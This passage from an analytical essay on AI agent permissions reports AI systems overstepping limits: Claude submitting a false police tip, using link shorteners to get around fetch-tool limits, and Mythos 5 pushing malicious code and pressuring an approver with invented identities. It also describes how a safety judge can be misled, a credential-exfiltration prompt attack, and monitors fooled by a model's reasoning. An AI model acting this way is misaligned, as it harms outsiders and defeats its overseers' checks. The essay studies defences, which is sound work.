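4. A blocked action goes back to the agent with the reason, and the agent can look for a safer route. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code asks the user.

Anthropic tested an early version on three sets of actions:

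| Error | Test set | Quick check alone | Both checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless action blocked | 10,000 real tool calls | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Overeager action missed | 52 real cases | 6.6% | 17% |
| Data leak missed | 1,000 synthetic cases | 1.8% | 5.7% |

An action is overeager when the agent is trying to help but goes beyond what the user authorised. With only 52 cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be between about 9% and 30%.

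Even with a false-positive rate of 0.4%, most of the judge's blocks could be mistakes, because dangerous actions are rare. Suppose one action in 1,000 is dangerous. Out of 10,000 actions, the judge would correctly block about eight of the ten dangerous ones and wrongly block about 40 harmless ones, so five in six blocks would be mistakes. If each block led to a prompt, users would soon learn to approve them. Sending blocked actions back to the agent avoids this, but gives the agent more attempts to get past a check that sometimes fails.

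In Anthropic's experiment with paid testers, the judge did much better than the testers, blocking 89% of the dangerous commands. The testers caught six of the 116 commands it missed, so requiring both approvals would have raised the total caught only from 937 to 943 out of 1,053. Anthropic also found serious unrequested harm in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with auto mode. That comparison is weaker evidence because users chose their own mode and another model graded the harm.

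Results depend heavily on the test. Apollo Research, a safety company, attacked the judge with synthetic cases, and after Anthropic strengthened it, its miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. But in a test described in Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*, auto mode missed 81% of the actions it should have stopped across 128 deliberately ambiguous server-management scenarios. Many of the missed actions were edits to project files, which skip the judge. A more accurate judge would not prevent those misses, which are failures of complete mediation.

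### How a judge can be misled

A judge that reads tool outputs can follow an injection in them, just as the agent can. Claude Code's judge receives only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic leaves out the agent's explanations so that a hijacked agent can't use them to persuade the judge to allow an action. If a file contains a request to send passwords to a web address, the judge never reads the request, but it can still block the agent's attempt to send them.

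Withholding the bill file from the judge keeps out the outsider's text but also removes evidence. The judge would see only the user's request and a call to send £240 to account 12345678, so it couldn't tell whether the account number came from the bill or the agent made it up. It could check the number if it had the file, but the outsider's text could then influence its decision.

The judge can also mistake something the user said for consent. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, it had identified the danger but made this error. When one user asked Claude Code to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change), the judge treated the request as permission to overwrite the project's history.

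An outsider can also write the prompt that a user submits. In February 2026, an Anthropic researcher testing the company's defences emailed a colleague a prompt to paste into Claude Code. The prompt mixed routine steps with instructions to read the colleague's cloud credentials and send them to an outside server. Claude did so in 24 of 25 attempts. A judge that compares actions with the user's request has little basis for blocking these, because the user submitted the instructions. Anthropic concludes that only limits on file and network access would have stopped the attack.

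Such limits also reduce the damage when a judge is wrong. If fixed rules release the actions in set $R$, refuse those in $F$ and leave those in $D$ to the judge, then a judge under an attacker's complete control can release at most

$$R \cup D.$$

Suppose the payment program releases payments to approved accounts, refuses anything above £500 a day, and asks the judge about new accounts within that limit. An outsider who fools the judge every time can take at most £500 a day. Hempel and colleagues confine the judge in KAIROS this way, but this gives no protection when $F$ is empty.

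### When a person should decide

The case for approval as the last safeguard is that a person may know something the system doesn't. For example, the user can phone the supplier, and a model that reads only the bill and the request can't replace that call. Surapani and colleagues also want every consequential action to be traceable to a person, who can contest it afterwards. However, the measured catch rates count against approval as a general safeguard, because they show that people rarely use what they know when the request is one of dozens.

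A more critical view is that approval mainly moves the blame to the user. A company can ask for approval of every action and, when something goes wrong, have a record that the user agreed. Michael and Roesner warn that frequent prompts can make users appear to be in control while they have less control in practice. Yan's participants reported similarly high control in all three arrangements, including the one that blocked the fewest unrequested actions. Raghu Nandakumara, a vice president at Illumio, told Help Net Security that regulators and courts hold the organisation that deploys an agent responsible for what it does. That addresses the vendor's responsibility, but it doesn't protect an employee whose name is on the approval.

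The evidence best supports requiring approval only for irreversible actions. This keeps requests rare, and *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, found that people already consider whether an action can be undone. Anthropic still recommends that users review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

It is hard to decide which actions are irreversible. Reading a private message changes nothing, but if the agent later passes the message on, nobody can undo the leak. Classifying tools automatically also introduces errors. When Yan had a model sort tools by their consequences, a rule of "never" failed to stop 14% of the tools it should have covered.

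A payment to a new account is an easy case for asking the user, because it is hard to reverse and the user can find out whether the account belongs to the supplier. The payment program could also require more than a click by leaving the account number blank and asking the user to enter it from an earlier invoice or a call to the supplier. It could then refuse the payment if that number differed from the one in the bill.

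## Whether authorisation can replace trust

Even when the user types in the supplier's account number, the agent takes the amount from the bill. The user's permission therefore covers payments of the wrong amount as well as the right one.

Shi and colleagues, who tried to prove that fixed permissions cannot govern agents, think authorisation long served as a proxy for trust because owners expected a program to behave predictably once a system had authenticated it and granted it rights. An agent's behaviour depends on what it has just read, so what it is allowed to do can differ from what it should do. Its permissions stay the same while its trustworthiness changes from one step to the next, which Shi and colleagues call the trust–authorisation mismatch.

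Let $A$ be the actions that a program's permissions allow, $B$ the actions it might actually take, and $W$ the actions its user wants. The unwanted actions that get past a permission check are

$$(A \cap B) \setminus W.$$

A text editor may have permission to delete every file its user owns, but its code deletes a file only on command. Its $B$ is small, so a large $A$ does little harm. An agent might take almost any action its tools allow, including almost any action in $A \setminus W$.

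### How well the proxy worked before agents

Hardy's compiler overwrote Tymshare's billing records while doing exactly what its code specified, which included writing to whatever file a customer named. Anyone who knew both the code and the file name could have predicted this, but the staff who gave the compiler its write access knew only the code.

Authorisation also fails as a proxy for trust when insiders misuse their access. Anderson's panel and Saltzer and Schroeder worried in the 1970s about hostile users with legitimate access. Robert Hanssen, an FBI agent who sold secrets to Moscow on and off between 1979 and 2001, took many of them from files that his job entitled him to open, so an access check would not have refused him.

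Treating authorisation as a proxy for trust is closer to how many organisations ran their systems, especially behind a network perimeter, than to what security researchers recommended. Least privilege would have little purpose if authorised programs and people could be relied on.

An AI agent still differs from both the spy and the compiler. Spies are few, and each needs a motive and risks prison. The compiler had one flaw, which programmers could find and repair. An agent has the compiler's borrowed authority and nearly the spy's range of possible actions, and a single sentence in a tool output can change which of those actions it takes.

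### Permitted but unwanted actions

During testing, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 filled in a police department's online form with a tip about a homicide. According to IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026), the model claimed to recall "seeing someone matching the description in the area" and left the name and contact fields blank. The model had seen nobody, but the form was open to the public, so a policy that let the agent submit web forms would have allowed the tip.

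This was one of the cases behind Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), which sorts Claude's unintended actions on real websites into four categories. They are not all examples of the mismatch:

| What Claude did | Had anyone set a limit? | What might have stopped it |
|---|---|---|
| Used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server | Yes, access to the server | Blocking requests to systems outside the task |
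| Submitted a sensitive form | Not on the form itself | A rule or an approval for submitting forms |
| Reached data behind a token or a fee | Yes, the token or the fee | Better enforcement by the website, or a narrower list of sites |
| Used link-shortening services to get around limits in its fetch tool | Yes, in the tool | Checking where a short link leads |

Only the form is a clear case of an action that every check allowed. In the other three cases, somebody had set a limit but had not enforced it on every route, which is a failure of complete mediation. Better authorisation could fix those failures without making the model more trustworthy.

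Anthropic considers the real-world impact minimal, although some of the websites belonged to federal, state and local government agencies. How often this happens is unknown. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds*, points out that Anthropic did not report the number of incidents, the number of transcripts reviewed or the share of runs affected. Anthropic has switched off live internet access for its internal evaluations until it can confirm that its new monitoring tools are reliable. The tools blocked every case Anthropic described, but they may do worse on cases nobody has found yet.

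Agents behaved worse in a cybersecurity test described in the *Incident Report* of the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. In the July 2026 test, agents had to solve a challenge on a simulated network, such as finding a protected piece of data. AISI ran the test 122 times with seven models. In 10 runs, an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations on the live internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) attributes nine of those runs to its own model, Claude Mythos 5.

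| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used invented identities to pressure the person who had to approve it. That person refused. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but judged that in several cases somebody's vigilance had only narrowly prevented it.

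AISI had given the agents internet access so that they could download tools, and had switched off the filters that normally block dangerous cyber activity. It had not told them to leave outsiders alone, partly because that had seemed unnecessary for models with alignment training. The network permission therefore covered every connection the agents made, although AISI had wanted only a small part of what the permission allowed.

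The 21% rate for Mythos 5 is weak evidence about ordinary use. In some runs, a mistake in the task prompt led the agent to conclude that no legitimate solution existed, although agents behaved the same way in other runs with correct instructions. The runs also weren't independent, because later agents found and used accounts that an earlier one had left online. Willison (2026) emphasised the setup, describing the incident as AISI accidentally attacking other companies while it tested models with their safety filters off.

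*Improving our alignment and security efforts* (Anthropic, 2026) contrasts AISI's deliberate decision to grant access with earlier incidents at Anthropic in which a misconfigured test environment was connected to the internet by mistake. In September, Anthropic published an analysis of four such incidents. In one, Claude Opus 4.7 correctly identified its target as a real company, but then treated the company as part of the exercise because it was reachable from the exercise network and had the same name as the fictional target. No prompt had specified which systems were in scope. Permission had served as a proxy for expected good behaviour, but here the model treated its ability to reach a system as permission to attack it.

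### Adjusting permission to measured trust

If trust changes during a run, permissions could change with it. That is the remedy Shi and colleagues propose. They divide each step of an agent's work into a belief about the world, an intention to act on it, and a permission to carry out the action. The first two receive trust scores and the third a risk score:

$$T_B = t_{\text{source}} \, t_{\text{confidence}} \, t_{\text{consistency}}, \qquad T_I = t_{\text{tool}} \, t_{\text{return}},$$

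$$R = \max(r_{\text{secrecy}},\, r_{\text{irreversibility}},\, r_{\text{reach}}).$$

The scores for belief rate where the information came from, how confident the model is, and whether it reaches the same conclusion when it reasons again. Those for intention rate the tool and whatever the tool is likely to return. Risk is the largest of three scores: for the secrecy of the data, the difficulty of undoing the action, and how far the damage could spread. The system then compares trust with risk:

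$$\text{ratio} = \frac{T_B \, T_I}{R}.$$

Above a high threshold, the action goes ahead. Below a low one, the system refuses it, and anything in between goes to the user.

The main example is the Doubao AI Phone, which has an agent built into its system software. In December 2025, reports blamed it after services such as WeChat and Alipay froze many users' accounts. Users had asked the agent to grab tickets or flash-sale goods, and it tapped the screen every 50 milliseconds, which triggered the services' bot defences. The phone's permission check had allowed the taps because the users had given the agent full control of the screen.

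Shi and colleagues score the belief at 1.0, since the instruction came clearly from the user, and the harmless intention at 0.9. The plan gets 0.2 because no person taps that fast, and the risk is 0.9 because the apps handle payments. The ratio is

$$\frac{1.0 \times 0.9 \times 0.2}{0.9} = 0.2,$$

far below their threshold of 1.2, so the system blocks the taps.

The answer is right, but the rapid tapping turns out not to matter. If the agent tapped at a human pace and the plan scored a perfect 1.0, the ratio would rise only to 1.0. Even with every trust score at its maximum, it would be

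$$\frac{1}{0.9} \approx 1.11.$$

A purchase with a risk of 0.9 cannot reach Shi and colleagues' threshold of 1.2, however the agent makes it. They suggest adding random delays until the taps look human, but this would not get the agent past the threshold, and it would help the agent get around a defence that the ticket seller had set up deliberately. They also suggest highlighting the button for the user to press, which works but does not require a score.

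The second example has the same problem. Hidden text in an advertisement instructs an agent to transfer money. The risk is 1.0 and the threshold is 1.5, so even perfect trust would fall short. The ratio is 0.027, which means refusal under the paper's own bands, yet in the example the system asks the user whether to proceed. The measurement of trust therefore works as a fixed rule that agents may not make payments by themselves.

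Shi and colleagues chose these scores for their examples and did not measure them. They point to benchmarks that could supply some of the scores, but a benchmark result is an average over other people's tasks. A score of 0.9 is calibrated if the thing it rates turns out well nine times in ten. Without calibration, a threshold of 1.2 has no clear meaning. Shi and colleagues do present the framework as a way to organise research, not as a rigid guide, and they list reliable measures of a model's uncertainty as an open problem.

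One merit of multiplying the scores is that a single very low score drags down the whole product. But if the scores are meant as probabilities, multiplying them assumes that they fail independently. One hostile web page could lower the scores for source, consistency and returned data together, and the product would count it three times. The result also depends on how many things the designer scores. Five scores of 0.9 multiply to 0.59, and adding a sixth measure would reduce trust in nearly every action, even when it found nothing wrong.

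Security researchers tried to quantify the risk of access decisions long before AI agents existed. Risk-adaptive access control responded to a complaint in US defence circles that fixed clearances kept urgent information from people who needed it. In *Fuzzy Multi-Level Security* (2007), Cheng, Rohatgi and colleagues estimated the risk of each access as the probability of damage multiplied by its size. Their model allowed low-risk access, denied high-risk access, and allowed access with precautions when the risk was in between. Other proposals limited the total risk each person could take.

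The older formula works better for reliable agents. Suppose an agent makes a £240 payment, all of which is lost if it goes wrong. Raising the agent's reliability from 99% to 99.9% cuts the expected loss from £2.40 to £0.24, but at a risk of 0.9 it only raises the ratio of trust to risk from 1.10 to 1.11. Risk also cannot exceed 1, so the ratio doesn't reflect the difference between a very large loss and an enormous one.

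The older schemes were also hard to calibrate, because nobody knows the probability that a particular officer will leak a file. But an officer's clearance rested on a background investigation and changed slowly. An agent's score needs recalculating after every tool output, and an outsider may have written the text used to calculate it.

The most damaging objection to trust scores is that if permission grows with trust, anyone who can inflate the score gains rights. The agent might inflate its own score. Anthropic tested monitors that read a model's written reasoning, and they missed an incident in which Mythos 5 had published a malicious software package, because they concluded from the reasoning that the environment was a simulation. Asking the model directly doesn't solve this. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, found that Mythos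 5 often attacked in situations where it said, when asked, that an attack would harm real people. They found similar results in other companies' models.

A defender of trust scores can reply that a score need never add a right. Let $A_{\max}$ be a fixed ceiling that the score cannot raise. At step $t$, with trust $T_t(a)$ in action $a$, risk $R(a)$ and threshold $\theta$, the agent may take the actions in

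$$A_t = \{\, a \in A_{\max} : T_t(a) \ge \theta\, R(a) \,\}.$$

Someone who fakes perfect trust then gets at most $A_{\max}$, though an outsider could still stop a genuine payment by lowering the score. This version is sound, but the ceiling provides the security, and the score can only reduce the amount allowed below it. For the bill, even that reduction is crude, because a score based on the source can't distinguish a genuine bill from a forged one.

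### Treating the agent as hostile

The ceiling can also be the only defence. On this view, designers should assume that the agent will attempt anything, rather than try to work out $B$, and make $A$ as small as the task allows.

Pirch and colleagues compare an agent to an operating system. The harness is the kernel, the tools are its system calls, and the language model is the user, an untrusted party whose every request needs checking. The four agents they tested fall short of this design because they all enforce file permissions at the same privilege level as the code that processes incoming text.

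One attraction of authorisation is that nobody has to settle why the agent acted. Millstone and colleagues write that a forbidden call may result from an attack, a failure of the model or the ordinary pursuit of a task, and that their guarantees hold whichever the cause. This would have been useful in July, when AISI could not be certain at which points its agents were treating the internet as real, because a blocked connection has the same effect either way. In a later account of the same incident, AISI (2026) concludes that a test environment must prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected. Anthropic likewise believes that its four incidents would not have happened if the environments had been cut off from the internet as intended.

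Cutting off AISI's agents from the internet entirely would have left them without the tools they were supposed to download. A list of approved websites would have worked poorly, because the same site can provide useful downloads and accept harmful uploads. Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code to GitHub, which is also one of the main places to get software tools. In Anthropic's incident, the malicious package went to PyPI, the public repository from which most people install Python software. The rule therefore has to distinguish operations as well as addresses, allowing agents to fetch but not publish. Data could still leak under this rule, because fetching can also send data out.

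Treating an agent as if it were actually hostile would rule out most of what people want agents for. Nobody would let a bookkeeper they knew to be a thief spend £500 a day. Users accept that limit for an agent because they expect it to pay the right suppliers nearly all the time, so the limit reflects some trust. Tightening the limits until no trust is needed prevents agents from doing a lot of useful work. The checker that Millstone and colleagues built almost eliminated failures, but agents completed fewer requests with it. A ban on submitting forms would have stopped the false police tip, but also every useful booking and application the agent might make. Pirch and colleagues accept that some of what agents can do remains insecure by design.

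People who favour fixed limits can answer that they assume hostility to calculate the worst case, not because they predict it. Banks cap what one clerk may approve without believing that the clerk steals. The cap lets the bank state its largest possible loss in advance, which studying the clerk's character would not. I find this answer persuasive as far as it goes.

 A bank still checks references before it hires, though, because the cap does nothing about the losses beneath it.

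### Reliability inside the limits

The third answer gives the two kinds of protection different jobs. Limits determine how much can go wrong, and the model's reliability determines how often it does. If $L$ is the most that one action can cost and $p$ the probability that the agent gets it wrong, then

$$\text{expected loss} \le p \, L.$$

A smaller limit reduces the possible loss $L$ but not its probability $p$, while better training reduces $p$ but not $L$, so neither can replace the other. Anthropic likewise describes secure infrastructure as one of several necessary layers and says that Claude should behave appropriately when the others fail.

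The evidence that $p$ varies between models is good. Anthropic rebuilt the situation behind its worst incident as a simulation in which the only solution lay outside the permitted scope. Given the same opportunities, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so about 30% of the time. The newer models did so only after stating, correctly, that their environment was simulated, so their rates on real systems might be lower.

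Stating the limits to a model can also help. When Anthropic replayed parts of Opus 4.7's run with added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often. But clearer signs that the environment was real hardly changed what Mythos 5 did, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. An instruction is therefore worth including, but how much it lowers $p$ depends on the model.

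Relying on $p$ is risky because nobody knows it in advance. Anthropic's checks before release did not detect misalignment this severe. People who believe $p$ is low are also tempted to raise $L$. AISI relied on the models' training instead of limiting their internet access. It had judged open access acceptable for earlier models and, by its own account, did not revisit that judgement quickly enough as models became more capable.

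A user can get some evidence by starting with small stakes and keeping a record. If the agent has paid $n$ bills without an error, the highest error rate that fits this record at the usual 95% level satisfies

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \qquad \text{so} \quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

After 300 correct payments, the user can be fairly confident that the error rate is below 1%. This assumes that future bills resemble past ones and that the model stays the same, so the count should restart after an upgrade.

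The record also doesn't measure how the agent will respond to an attack. An outsider who has found a text that works will send it, so $p$ is close to 1 for that bill whatever the record shows. The limit therefore has to be a loss the user could bear if an attacker succeeded. Within that limit, a good record can justify letting the agent handle more without asking. Of the three answers, this one fits the evidence best, since it explains why both AISI and Anthropic went on to investigate their models' behaviour after tightening their networks.

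### What remains for the agent to decide

How much this leaves to the model is easiest to see on a bill with no attacker at all. Suppose the supplier is genuine and bill.txt gives a total of £240, or £228 for payment by the 10th. It also mentions a £40 credit for returned goods, which the supplier has not yet deducted. Today is the 8th, so the user owes £188. The user has 12 approved accounts and has spent nothing today. Each check below adds to the ones above it:

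| Check | Payments the agent could make first |
|---|---|
| Bank credential alone | Any amount in the account, to anyone |
| Limit of £500 a day | Up to £500, to anyone |
| List of 12 approved accounts | 600,000, counting every amount in pence |
| Account number entered by the user | 50,000 |
| Amount must appear in the bill | Three: £240, £228 or £40 |

The checks rule out nearly every possible payment, but the last one also rules out the correct payment of £188, because the agent has to calculate that figure and it appears nowhere in the file. Dropping the last check allows the correct payment again, along with 49,999 others.

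The remaining defences don't help to choose among the possible payments. Every figure comes from the same file and has the same provenance label, and the trust ratio is the same for every payment. Confinement ensures that the payment reaches the monitor, but the monitor could reject £228 only if it could interpret the credit. The agent could also wait until the 11th and lose the discount, which no check on payments would prevent.

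The user could write rules for discounts and credits, but the next bill might contain a disputed item or a deposit already paid. A user who writes a rule for every such case has done most of the bookkeeping. Asking the user to confirm the amount creates similar work, because they have to read the bill to know that £188 is right.

The limits do cap the size of the mistake. At worst, the agent sends £500 today to a supplier who was due £188, and the user has to ask for £312 back.
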